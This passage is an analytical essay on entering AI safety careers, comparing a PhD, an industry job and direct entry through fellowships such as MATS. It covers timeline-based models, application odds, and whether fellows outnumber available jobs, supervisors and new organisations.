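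He went further in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, where he had managed the advising team. He said people need not plan for the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. If Hanna needs five years to become useful, she can't help if AGI comes in three, so she loses little by ignoring that possibility and should plan for worlds in which she can make a difference. Even if AGI were ten years away, he thought it could make sense to spend seven or eight of those years preparing and two or three doing the work. He thought timelines would have to be extremely short to decide on their own whether someone should prepare first.

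#### With 2026 forecasts

Forecast timelines have shortened a good deal since then. Todd told Qureshi he was shocked in February 2026 to hear people with some of the best forecasting records give a 10% chance of automated AI research that year.

A rough extension of the model shows how much of Lawsen's argument still holds. Suppose Hanna starts in mid-2027 and sees a 40% chance that AI takes over AI research at the end of 2029, a 40% chance that this happens in mid-2034, and a 20% chance of a plateau until mid-2049. She would do half a unit of useful safety work a year during a five-year PhD, and none during two years in a software job. The table shows how many times more productive each path would have to make her afterwards to match direct entry.

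| Value of a year's safety work | Five-year PhD | Two-year software job |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every year | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Falls by 10% a year | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Falls by 20% a year | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The probabilities are invented, but the first row supports Lawsen. Although Hanna gives automation by 2029 a 40% chance, the PhD only has to make her one and a half times as productive to be worth doing. This is because the plateau, despite having only a 20% chance, contains so many working years that it accounts for more than half of her expected career.

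The lower rows support Lawsen's case less well. Todd argues that an individual can achieve less as AI safety becomes less neglected, so early work is worth more than late work. If its value falls by 20% a year, the PhD has to make Hanna more than three times as productive. Lawsen replied that most of the useful work on making AI systems pursue the right aims will happen shortly before AGI arrives, because researchers will know by then what they are dealing with, though he admits this view is controversial. He also expects a growing field to need people who can direct newcomers, which would make an experienced manager or research lead more valuable. If he is right on both points, the value of a year's work may not fall at all, and the first row applies.

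The table also shows that short preparation is much safer than long preparation. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd argued that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up the lost work within roughly four or five years of starting, so the year is worthwhile even with a horizon that short. His estimate holds if they still do about a third of their normal work during that year. If they do none, they break even six years after starting. He added that career capital now deserves a bit less weight than it used to, and that most people should plan over something like five or ten years. That leaves room for a year or two of machine learning engineering or a quick move into policy, but a five-year PhD would take up at least half of that time.

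Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years, so the route looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. It looks much stronger to someone who expects transformative AI in ten, because they would have about five years left to lead research.

#### How far fit can outweigh timelines

The table can be used to check 80,000 Hours' claim that fit matters more than timelines, because fit determines how productive the PhD makes Hanna. A student who has an excellent supervisor and thrives on working alone might become four times as productive as she would otherwise have been, while one who is isolated and badly supervised might gain nothing. That difference can outweigh even the gap between the top and bottom rows. Shorter timelines still raise the standard a PhD has to meet, so an average student with an average offer could reasonably accept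 it with twenty years left but should probably decline it if she expects seven.

Hanna has to test her fit for a PhD. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that enjoying a master's thesis is weak evidence of fit, because a PhD lasts longer and often has a different topic and supervisor. It recommends trying an internship or a fellowship first. 80,000 Hours suggests working as a research assistant and asking a professor's former students frank questions. She could still drop out, but the first year or two of an American PhD are often mostly classes, so a student who leaves early may have little research to show for it.

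Lawsen set limits on his own advice too. He thought it was a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into the work. Anyone with a research engineering offer from an AI safety team they respect should take it, he said in the interview, because doing the job is one of the best ways to prepare for it. Ngo also accepted that some people who fit very well and learn very fast should go straight in. Lawsen worried about people who couldn't get such a job and settled for something worse because they felt the work was urgent. Some turned down a top engineering internship to teach themselves research alone, and others who might have made good researchers did organising work they disliked.

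A full-time fellowship falls between that job and that solitary project. It provides the mentor and feedback that independent beginners lack, but it ends after a few months, and Hanna would then have to find the job.

### Drifting away, and doing harm on the way

Someone who leaves to prepare may never come back. They may gradually lose their original motivation, which effective altruists call value drift and Ngo conceded was a serious concern. He also described people who fall into "continually creating career capital without ever using it". Neither he nor Gleave estimates how many people this happens to. If half of those who prepare elsewhere never move into AI safety, the ones who do have to be twice as useful to make up for it.

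Money makes drift more likely. Gleave points out that starting a PhD makes a new graduate feel richer but means a huge pay cut for someone leaving an industry job. He advises people who take the industry job first to live on a fairly strict budget, so that their spending doesn't rise with their salary. Of Hanna's offers, the software job is therefore probably the most exposed to drift, though it is also the best protected against short timelines.

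She can reduce the risk by staying in touch with the field. Gleave suggests conferences, reading groups, and working for a time from a shared office used by safety researchers, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A part-time SPAR project would also keep her in touch. Ngo's replies were about the whole movement. He thought that people who became senior in other industries would find opportunities that insiders missed, and that someone who turned out to be very good at another career could stay in it and use her position to help. That may be good for the world, but it doesn't add a researcher to AI safety.

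Preparing elsewhere can also do harm. 80,000 Hours says the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, probably at a leading AI company. Engineers there may spend their time making models more capable, which many people in AI safety think brings the dangers of AI closer. 80,000 Hours lists the risk of doing harm as the most important drawback of a technical safety career, and says experts disagree about how harmful these engineering jobs are.

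Preparation may have done harm in another field. Before 2019, one of the organization's advisers was too relaxed about the dangers of certain biology research. The person they were advising published some of it to advance their career, and later regretted it, fearing that the work might contribute to dangerous technologies.

The risk depends heavily on the job. A PhD on testing language models for deception adds little to the models' abilities. So does a software job on a payments system, though Hanna would learn less about machine learning there. A job training larger models would teach her the most but carries the most risk. Direct entrants face a similar choice, since some lab fellowships and residencies include work on making models more capable. Hanna should therefore find out which team she would join before accepting the software job.

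## The case for entering through a fellowship straight away

Advisers who favour direct entry accept that Hanna would learn a lot in a PhD or a software job. They argue that she could learn most of it inside AI safety, where she would do the work from the first month and people who might later hire her could watch her do it. They also see a fellowship as a low-commitment way to find out whether she likes the work.

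Neel Nanda took a similar route before most of the programs existed. After his first degree he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on three AI safety internships instead. By 26 he was leading the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how neural networks work internally. He has no PhD, and credits most of his success to luck. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he told listeners who were worried about AI but unsure when to start, "I think you should just do it now." He said his own choice would be much more obvious today, because AI is plainly changing the world and there are more jobs and programs like MATS.

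### If time is short

Nanda refuses to publicly forecast when AGI will arrive. He thinks it could come very soon, in 10 to 20 years or much later, and that nobody has good enough reasons to rule any of these out. He argues that people in the field should plan for all three but put a lot of their effort into preparing for the earliest, because it is likely enough to worry about and much of that work would still be useful if AGI came later.

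Alex Lawsen's advice to ignore dates too early for Hanna to make a difference applies only if she takes a long route. If she can do useful work after a few months of training, 2029 is one of the dates she can plan for.

In January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd gave 2033 as his central estimate for AGI, with about a 20% chance by 2028. He would still give most weight to the possibility that it arrives before 2033, because that would leave less time for research and policy and might therefore be more dangerous.

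Suppose Hanna starts in mid-2027 and AI takes over AI research at the end of 2029. After a three-month fellowship and a six-month extension, she would have about 21 months left to work in the field. If she spent two years in a software job first, she would have six months left. If she started a PhD instead, she would be only halfway through it by the end of 2029. The comparison assumes that she finds a job as soon as the extension ends.

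Kidd has also suggested that the argument is weaker if timelines are longer. In a comment on MATS's strategy, he wrote that the program had been trying since 2022 to "parallelize" AI safety, with many people pursuing different lines of research at once, but that more careful, sequential research seems prudent in that case.

### Learning the field by working in it

Nanda tells newcomers to interpretability to learn only what they need to start, and then do research. His advice, which he last updated in September 2025, has three stages. In the first, the beginner spends at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. She revises linear algebra, codes a small transformer and learns the main techniques, then moves on even if she doesn't feel ready.

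The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. The ideas don't have to be good, and a beginner can extend someone else's paper. In the third stage, which she would reach in about two months if working full-time, she works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops each project afterwards unless it is going very well. Eventually one of these projects grows into a paper.

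Nanda orders the skills by how quickly a person gets feedback on them. A programmer knows within minutes or hours whether her code works. It can take weeks to learn whether a research direction was promising, and months to learn whether a project was worth doing. He thinks beginners should practise the fast skills first and rely on a mentor for the slow ones, since the mentor needs very little time to use them. Nanda meets each pair of his MATS fellows for an hour and a half a week and often doesn't read their code. To learn the slow skills faster, he suggests writing down what the mentor will say before each meeting and comparing it with what the mentor says.

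This is close to Adam Gleave's argument for a PhD, that a supervisor's regular feedback teaches judgment faster than working alone does. Nanda agrees that a good PhD supervisor can do this, but says a good manager can too. He thinks the differences between individual supervisors and managers matter more than the difference between universities and industry. He also tells people who start a PhD to look for better options at least every six months and to leave if they find one.

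A young field also changes quickly, and Nanda warns that people who have followed interpretability from outside are often out of date. His example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Researchers published a wave of papers making small improvements to it, and by September 2025 he thought newcomers should mostly avoid adding more. A student who had planned a thesis around that work a year earlier would have had to change course, and might have learned this later than someone working beside the researchers who changed their minds.

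In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a writer who quit a PhD describes regularly thinking of experiments that never got run for lack of computing power. MATS fellows have a computing budget, so lack of money is less likely to stop them from trying an idea.

Early entrants can also become senior quickly. Nanda says that someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people almost regardless of talent. Kidd cites an estimate that AI safety grows by about 25% a year. At that rate, the field would be 2.4 times as large in four years, and someone who joined today would have been in it longer than nearly 60% of the people then working there, even if nobody had left. But a new arrival with a PhD might still be the better research lead, because time in the field isn't the same as skill.

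Nanda's sequence may not work as well outside his own field of interpretability, which he calls unusually easy to learn alone because the experiments are cheap and fast and there is plenty of teaching material. Someone who wants to advise a government gets feedback much more slowly.

### Reaching the hiring bar

Kidd calls MATS an "accelerant" for people who could already do the work or nearly could. Hiring managers tell him they have the money and the need to hire but that applicants aren't good enough, and he wants the program to bring people up to the level they require. Fellows' median age is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree and about 15% have a PhD. For the few exceptional ones, he thinks the program's main job is to get out of their way. It is hard to tell how much time fellows gain. Kidd argued that the fair comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city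 with many AI safety organisations and hope to find a mentor there.

Nanda thinks the mentor's reference is a large part of what MATS adds. He says hiring managers have very little information about applicants, who all present themselves as a perfect fit, and American referees exaggerate so much that employers learn little from references by people they don't know. But someone hiring in AI safety probably knows a MATS mentor, or knows a colleague who does. Kidd adds two other signals, that the fellow got through a demanding selection process and that she has a paper with her name on it.

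Some mentors later hire their fellows. Arthur Conmy was a MATS fellow under Nanda and now runs the applied interpretability team under him at Google DeepMind. Josh Engels, another of Nanda's fellows, left his PhD a few years early to join him. Engels had already written several strong interpretability papers before MATS, so his PhD may have helped him as much as the fellowship did. His case supports Nanda's view that a PhD is worth starting for some people but not always worth finishing.

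### Three months, with a fallback

In 2026, an adviser at 80,000 Hours who had spoken with hundreds of people trying to enter the field wrote that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds could do it within three months. The adviser recommended six steps:

1. Spend a couple of dozen hours on the main readings, enough to hold a half-hour conversation about the problems and some possible solutions.
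2. Read job advertisements to see which skills employers want, and test a few of them in projects that take a weekend or a few evenings.
3. Apply for fellowships and some jobs, even without being sure of being competitive.
4. Talk to people in the field, if possible by visiting San Francisco, London or Washington.
5. If the applications fail, practise with specific goals and build up a set of side projects.
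6. Publish the work, so that employers can see it and other people can point out mistakes.

The adviser suggests spending about a quarter of application time on dream jobs and half on the main target. The rest can go to jobs outside AI safety that would build a particular skill in a year, such as software engineering, communications or working for a member of Congress. Someone without much relevant experience may need to take one of these jobs first.

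This version of direct entry still includes preparing elsewhere for about a year, as a second choice. This is close to Benjamin Todd's view that a year of preparation is often worth the time. The main difference is that someone following the guide applies first and prepares elsewhere if that fails. The rejections then help show what she needs to learn.

Three months is optimistic for anyone who enters through MATS. The program starts in January, more than four months after its September deadline, and then runs for 12 weeks. Other writers allow more time. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* estimates about a year to learn the skills and find a job. In an older post, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, the writer thought that a couple of months of study could improve a person's chances a lot, but that even one of the top five candidates for a job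 is more likely to be rejected than hired.

The 80,000 Hours adviser cites as evidence that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. That doesn't show how many people followed them and found nothing, which Hanna would need to know to judge her chances. The steps are still sensible, and most take little time or money. The promise of three months probably describes what a well-prepared person can do, and Hanna, with two papers, may be one.

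### How cheap the test is

Applying can itself be a test of fit. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a report. He planned to invite about 32 of them to a paid five-week online phase and about 8 of those to the full program. He encouraged people unsure whether they wanted to do interpretability to apply, because the task would teach them a lot about whether they did. Some rejected applicants told him they had enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research.

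The table compares how many hours different tests take. The hours for SPAR and MATS assume 12 weeks, and those for a PhD assume 48 weeks of 40 hours each. The SPAR acceptance rate comes from an applicant who blogs as yeedrag.

| Test of fit | Working hours | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| A small project of one to five days | 8–40 | Anyone |
| Nanda's application task | 12–20 | Anyone |
| A SPAR project | 60–240 | About 18% of applicants, autumn 2025 |
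| A MATS fellowship | 480 | About 4–7% of applicants |
| The first year of a PhD | About 1,900 | Anyone with an offer |

A fellowship takes about a quarter as long as a year of a PhD, and the fellow does safety research throughout, while an American PhD student may spend that year mostly in classes. For someone who can get in, a fellowship is a quick and realistic test of safety research.

A fellowship can still mislead people about whether the field suits them. Nanda didn't much enjoy any of his three internships, and only found research he loved when he joined Anthropic's interpretability team afterwards. If he had judged the whole field by his first internship, he might have gone to Jane Street. A fellow tries a particular topic and mentor as well as AI safety in general, so one bad experience is weak evidence about the rest of the field. Most fellows do at least get a stream they wanted.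 According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 61% of the people who accepted places in summer 2026 went to one of their top three.

#### The odds of getting in

Suppose Hanna applies to five fellowships and has a 5% chance at each. If the decisions are independent, her chance of at least one offer is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

If the same weakness led every fellowship to reject her, her chance would stay at 5% however many she applied to. Her actual chance is somewhere in between. Many fellowships ask similar questions, and Astra accepts the references and coding test scores that applicants have already given MATS, so a poor reference or score can count against an applicant twice.

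Mentors also seem to look for similar things. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared applicants to the empirical track whom a mentor had ranked with those whom none had. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher composite score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of this came from the screen, which used the composite to decide who reached the mentors. Among people who did reach them, the figure was 68%, which leaves mentors a good deal of room to disagree.

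Applying to more streams within MATS doesn't help much. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* found that people who applied to more streams did better, but mainly because they were stronger applicants. Applying to a separate program probably gives a better second chance than applying to another MATS stream.

Suppose one applicant in five has a 20% chance at each program and the others have 1.25%. The average is still 5%. After five applications, the stronger applicants have a 67% chance of at least one offer, the weaker ones have 6%, and the average is 18%. Someone with Hanna's research record is probably closer to the first group. Five applications are a poor plan for her classmate with the same grades and no research, who should first do a SPAR project or publish some work.

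#### Hours and rejections

The blogger yeedrag recorded spending about 63 hours applying to seven programs. MATS took 22 of those hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS made no offer, although yeedrag had a perfect score on the coding test. SPAR, Astra and ERA did make offers, and Astra and ERA are full-time and paid. yeedrag used the same résumé for MATS, Astra and ERA but got different results, so the decisions were not entirely dependent on each other.

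At that average, five applications take about 45 hours. Someone rejected at the first stage of all five would spend about 15 hours, because yeedrag's initial forms took about three hours each. That is a small commitment for a student who applies while she still has other options, as Hanna does, but a larger one for a parent with a full-time job, who has to find those hours in the evenings and may get nothing for them.

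Rejection has other drawbacks too. Many programs send the same letter to everyone they reject, so applicants can't tell from it how close they came. Some will conclude that they aren't suited to the field and give up, often wrongly, since chance plays a large part near the cutoff.

In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. The gap is probably partly because people who came close are more likely to reapply, so it doesn't show that a person's chances double on a second attempt.

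### What a few months leave out

Three months is too short to teach someone to run their own research, and Nanda and Kidd don't claim otherwise. Nanda says learning to have good ideas takes a very long time, so he tells beginners to rely on a mentor's judgment. He also thinks the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn to do so.

Most MATS fellows spend more than three months in the program because they go on to the extension. They also don't need to be independent when they finish, because they can take jobs with managers. A fellowship only needs to make them good enough to hire, and they can learn the rest at work. Fellows who aren't hired, though, are left with a few months of guided research and little practice in working alone.

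Gaps in engineering skill are harder to fill. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. They can't yet work well in a large codebase written by hundreds of people, a skill he thinks is hard to learn outside a technology company. Hanna would learn it in her software job, but mostly not in a fellowship. So if she wants to join an AI company's safety team, a year or two as an engineer may be worth more to her than most advocates of direct entry acknowledge.

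Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and that staying in academia through a PhD is a strong option for many people. His advice to enter directly is mainly for people who are already close to the hiring bar.

### Location, and who gives the advice

The full-time programs are mostly in person and in a few expensive cities. MATS runs its winter 2027 program in Berkeley and London, though fellows can sometimes take part remotely or part-time. It covers living costs, accepts all nationalities, and says about half of its fellows are international. This removes much of the difficulty for a single graduate like Hanna, but it doesn't do much for someone who can't leave a child or a sick parent for three months. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are online, but neither pays a living wage. Nanda's five-week phase was also online, with most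 events between 5 and 8 p.m. UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

Remote participants may also benefit less. The 80,000 Hours adviser recommends moving to a city with many AI safety organisations if possible, because people there pass on so much in conversation. Without a program, a newcomer would have to pay for that move herself before knowing whether anyone would mentor her.

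The people who recommend fellowships most strongly often run them. Nanda recruits fellows and has hired some of them. Kidd runs MATS, which was sponsoring the podcast when he appeared on it, though the host said the episode was not part of the sponsorship. The host had also donated to MATS. 80,000 Hours doesn't run a fellowship, but it exists partly to move people into this kind of work.

This is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, but both men also give advice that discourages some applicants. Kidd advises many people to go back to university. Nanda lists reasons not to apply to him, including that his five-week phase is competitive enough to be stressful and leaves participants to organise their own time. He told 80,000 Hours that listeners should take his advice with "a mountain of salt", and that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. Impatient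 graduates are therefore the most likely to hear "do it now", even though they may be better off waiting.

Employers have less reason to promote the programs. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the answers of 38 people who run AI safety organisations. Asked how job seekers could best build their skills, several named the same programs, most often BlueDot Impact's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship for European policy work, then MATS and the fellowships at GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor concluded from the same survey that newcomers can contribute without ten years of experience or a rare skill.

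These answers suggest that fellowships are a useful step, but they don't show that the 38 leaders would choose a fellow over someone with a PhD. Some of their staff also probably mentor on the programs the leaders named. The most popular answer, a BlueDot Impact course, required the smallest commitment, and Hanna could finish one before deciding on any of her three offers.

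## The case that there are now more fellows than jobs

Some people in AI safety now claim that the fellowships graduate more people each year than the field's organisations can hire and supervise, so a fellow can do well and still end up without a job. They doubt that a capable person will find work in the field once she is ready, which advisers tend to assume whether they recommend preparing elsewhere or entering directly.

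The claim concerns the field's absorption capacity, the number of newcomers its organisations can hire, supervise and pay in a given period. It doesn't mean that AI safety has enough people. A hospital that is short of doctors may still turn away graduates if it has too few senior doctors to train them. The claim matters to Hanna because her fellowship ends after a few months, unlike her PhD or her software job.

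### Counting fellows and posts

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year. She had gathered every document she could find about hiring in the field in late April, but this estimate came from her own research, which was not yet published, and she did not list the programs it covered. 80,000 Hours reports a similar estimate from Constellation and from Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups: about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and about 300 fellows training for other work. Żurek entered the field through the Astra fellowship, which Constellation runs, so the two estimates may share some data.

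The well-known full-time programs account for only part of this total. MATS added 185 alumni between January and August 2026, and Pivotal takes about 25 people a round. Many of the 2,000 probably come from part-time programs, since a single SPAR round has had about 300 places.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best source on the number of jobs, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025. About 600 did technical work and 500 did governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers for 2022. For 2025, the analyst listed about 70 technical organisations and about 50 others, then made what they called "an intuitive guess" at the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. They estimated 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and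 15 at OpenAI. They also counted 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, so the total includes some of the people who run the fellowships.

On these figures, the field gained 700 jobs in three years, or about 230 a year. If it grew at the same pace in 2026, there would be nine to eleven new fellows for each new job.

### How far the ratio survives

The two field totals are not directly comparable. In 2022 the analyst assumed that each organisation started with one worker and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 they assumed that each had been its current size every year since its founding, and added organisations they had missed before. A reader noticed that the new data put more than 100 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while the old estimate had fewer than 50.

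A recount of 2022 by the newer method would therefore give more than 400 workers, and the growth since then would look smaller. The analyst's fitted growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, imply about 570 workers in 2022 and about 180 new posts a year. The estimate of new posts is probably too low, because the newer method leaves out growth inside existing organisations. For example, the data count 40 safety researchers at Anthropic from the year it was founded.

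Several other corrections shrink the ratio:

- Some people do more than one fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR.
- Some fellows are students who go back to their degrees. Most of them will want jobs later, so this delays the demand for posts more than it reduces it.
- The figure of 230 is net growth. When someone leaves AI safety altogether, her employer may hire a replacement, and that opening doesn't appear in the total.
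- The analyst may have missed many workers. One reader reckoned from the size of past revisions that the count was 50% to 100% too low.
- The field may have grown faster in 2026. Nobody has published a count for that year, but Żurek reports that two of the main grantmaking teams more than doubled within a year.

A figure from 80,000 Hours supports the reader who suspected an undercount. It writes that nearly 1,000 people who have taken part in BlueDot Impact's courses now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the whole field had only 1,100 workers, almost all of them would have taken part in those courses. Either the field is much larger, or BlueDot Impact counts more jobs as AI safety, or both.

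The table combines the corrections, starting from 2,250 fellows, the middle of Żurek's range. It assumes that a fifth of the places go to people who do another fellowship and that 30% of the remaining fellows return to a degree, which leaves about 1,260 people looking for work. It also assumes that 10% of workers leave the field each year and that employers replace them.

| Case | Field size | Growth in a year | Openings in a year | Fellows per opening | Fellows per opening, if half suit new researchers |
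|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1,100 | 25% | 385 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Middle | 1,650 | 30% | 660 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Generous | 2,200 | 40% | 1,100 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The shares and growth rates are guesses, except for the 25%, which is the estimate Ryan Kidd cites. The last column is the fairer comparison, because many openings are for operations staff or senior people, and PhDs and engineers who never did a fellowship compete for the rest. On these assumptions, there are somewhere between two and seven fellows for each opening they could realistically fill, which is still a surplus but a smaller one than ten to one.

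MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. That rate would be impossible across all the programs if there were even two fellows per opening. But MATS is among the most selective programs, so its alumni may do better than most. Żurek doubts that the share across all fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons it might be lower, particularly for short and remote programs.

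A count of vacancies would settle much of this question, but nobody has published one. Żurek's list of missing data includes a reliable estimate of how many people work on AI safety in 2026 and almost all information about hiring at governance organisations.

The surplus is also likely to last, because a fellowship place turns over much faster than a job. If a program fills a place three times a year and researchers stay in their jobs for four years, a field that isn't growing would need twelve jobs to absorb the alumni from that one place.

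By the same reasoning, 1,260 new people a year from the programs would fill 6,300 posts if each stayed for five years. A field of 1,100 growing by 25% a year would take almost eight years to reach that size, and a field of 2,200 nearly five. Until then, many more people could try to enter the field directly through a fellowship than would succeed, and fellows who finished would have to compete harder, wait or work elsewhere.

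### Why posts stay empty

AI safety employers still complain that they can't fill jobs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship. But when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied, according to 80,000 Hours.

The number of applicants per job is a poor measure of the surplus, because each person applies for many jobs. If 100 people each apply for 20 of the same 40 jobs, the average job attracts 50 applicants, although there are 2.5 people per job. 80,000 Hours adds that the few candidates who meet employers' standards tend to get several offers. The rest are competing for jobs that employers may prefer to leave empty.

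Fellowship organisers, like the employers, seem to think that strong applicants are scarce. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many of them take under 3% of applicants. At least a few governance programs do the same. The organisers may also be rejecting good applicants by mistake.

#### Supervisors

Technical work is mainly short of people who can supervise. Most fellows are junior and need help from someone more experienced. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers, and their answers suggest that organisations without enough senior researchers choose newcomers who can already work alone.

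The number of available supervisors limits hiring. Suppose a fifth of a 1,100-person field can supervise, and each supervisor can take on one new employee a year. The field can then hire 220 newcomers a year, regardless of how many people apply or how much money it has. Mentoring a fellow takes far less time than managing an employee, so at the recent MATS ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, the same 220 people could mentor nearly 800 fellows a year across three cohorts.

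Research managers could ease the shortage, but they are hard to find too. Żurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be an excellent researcher, so some fellows who struggle to get research jobs might do more good in this role. But most of them applied to fellowships because they wanted to do research.

#### Operations staff and grantmakers

Organisations also struggle to hire people to run their operations. They can recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they usually want a head of operations or chief of staff who is both experienced and committed to the mission. Żurek says they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without the commitment. One unfilled post can prevent several other hires, because a growing organisation needs someone to run hiring and payroll and keep its projects on track before it can employ more researchers.

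Grantmakers decide which new posts get money. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, estimates that there are only 30 to 60 of them worldwide. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, an average of more than $3 million each. Hazell says the teams are so stretched that they leave promising opportunities unfunded, any of which may include several jobs for fellows.

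Żurek estimates that well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which can't fund some categories of project. She found disagreement over how senior a grantmaker must be. 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as a job people reach after years in a field, while Hazell says it was his first real AI safety job after graduate school. If his path is typical, grantmaking is one of the few scarce roles that recent fellows could fill soon.

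#### Policy jobs

Fellows can't always take the jobs that are open. A policy job may require living in Washington or Brussels, or having a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Żurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and guessed that they graduate several hundred people a year. Some of them will compete for a few jobs in their own country while posts elsewhere stay empty.

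### A pipeline built for researchers

Clay has argued that the shortages come from the design of the training programs. By his count, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people who didn't want to do research. Research fellows gain contacts and a way to prove their commitment, so they have an advantage even when they apply for non-research jobs. Someone who is average at research but exceptional at organising may never get through the first selection, and may conclude that she isn't needed in AI safety.

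The numbers fit this argument. About 45% of the workers in the 2025 count did non-technical work, but only about 13% of the fellows expected in 2026 were training for something other than research. The two categories don't match exactly, because much non-technical work is policy research. Still, the share of fellows training for research is much higher than the share of workers doing it.

Żurek says research fellowships rarely admit people with general skills. Without a fellowship, they find it hard to show employers that they understand the field, so most have to rely on personal connections. She thinks organisers of university AI safety groups are the natural candidates for generalist jobs, but says most of them want to be researchers, since they often study computer science and technical posts usually pay better.

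Researchers also end up running organisations. A researcher may take over out of duty when nobody else is available. This hides the vacancy, and the field loses some of her research. Employers could reply that a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, while an experienced manager can't easily learn enough machine learning to decide which projects matter. That is a good reason to choose a researcher to lead a research group, but a weaker one for choosing a researcher to run finance or events.

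Żurek wrote in her post that almost no pools of people with experience of building a field exist outside AI safety. When one reader doubted this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common community or job title. Another reader pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have tens of thousands of organisers, and suggested that AI safety was looking in the wrong places. Part of the shortage may therefore be due to poor searching, which is easier to fix than a lack of training.

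### Founding more organisations

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argued that the field needs more founders. He wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, while the number of working researchers in the field was growing by only 25% a year. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would become only about six times larger. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would take 78%.

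Kidd thinks existing organisations can't expand that fast and that the field discourages people from starting new ones. Researchers get more status than founders and often more pay, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He asked career advisers to treat founding as a main career path and funders to invite proposals for new organisations. He admitted that he had less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder, he had a conflict of interest.

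Others have begun to act on the idea. Besides the new founders' track at MATS, Coefficient Giving put out a 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, citing "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

Employing 1,000 extra fellows a year would take more than 100 new AI safety organisations a year, if each grew to nine staff, the average for technical organisations in the 2025 count. Żurek estimates that people start a few dozen a year at most, and that fewer survive. If 20 of each year's new organisations grew to nine staff, they would eventually provide 180 jobs. Each new organisation would also need its own leader and operations staff, who are already in short supply.

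#### What the critics say

One of Kidd's readers wanted many more organisations but thought his argument for them was weak, because anyone who simply wants the field to grow could help a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind take on more people. The reader also feared that young founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which might speed up AI development. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

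Another reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* considered founding too hard for most newcomers, because a founder constantly has to judge what is worth doing, has no mentor to defer to, and may never get a clear signal that she was wrong. This reader could think of almost no successful organisation without at least one very experienced cofounder. Someone else asked whether Apollo Research had one when it began. Apollo is a partial exception, and a discouraging example for a 22-year-old, because Marius Hobbhahn started it after pausing a PhD and doing a MATS fellowship.

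Newcomers may also copy organisations that already exist. One commenter saw little use in a fifth company that tests AI models or a fourth interpretability lab, and thought founders should look for neglected problems. Another pointed out that a normal startup learns from its customers, while an AI safety nonprofit learns mostly from funders, AI companies and its own social circle, so it can grow for years without doing anything useful.

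A former recruiter warned that a program can multiply harm as well as good. Between 2018 and 2020 they worked at workshops meant to recruit people for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The clearest change they saw was in a participant who left a job outside machine learning to make models more capable at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm.

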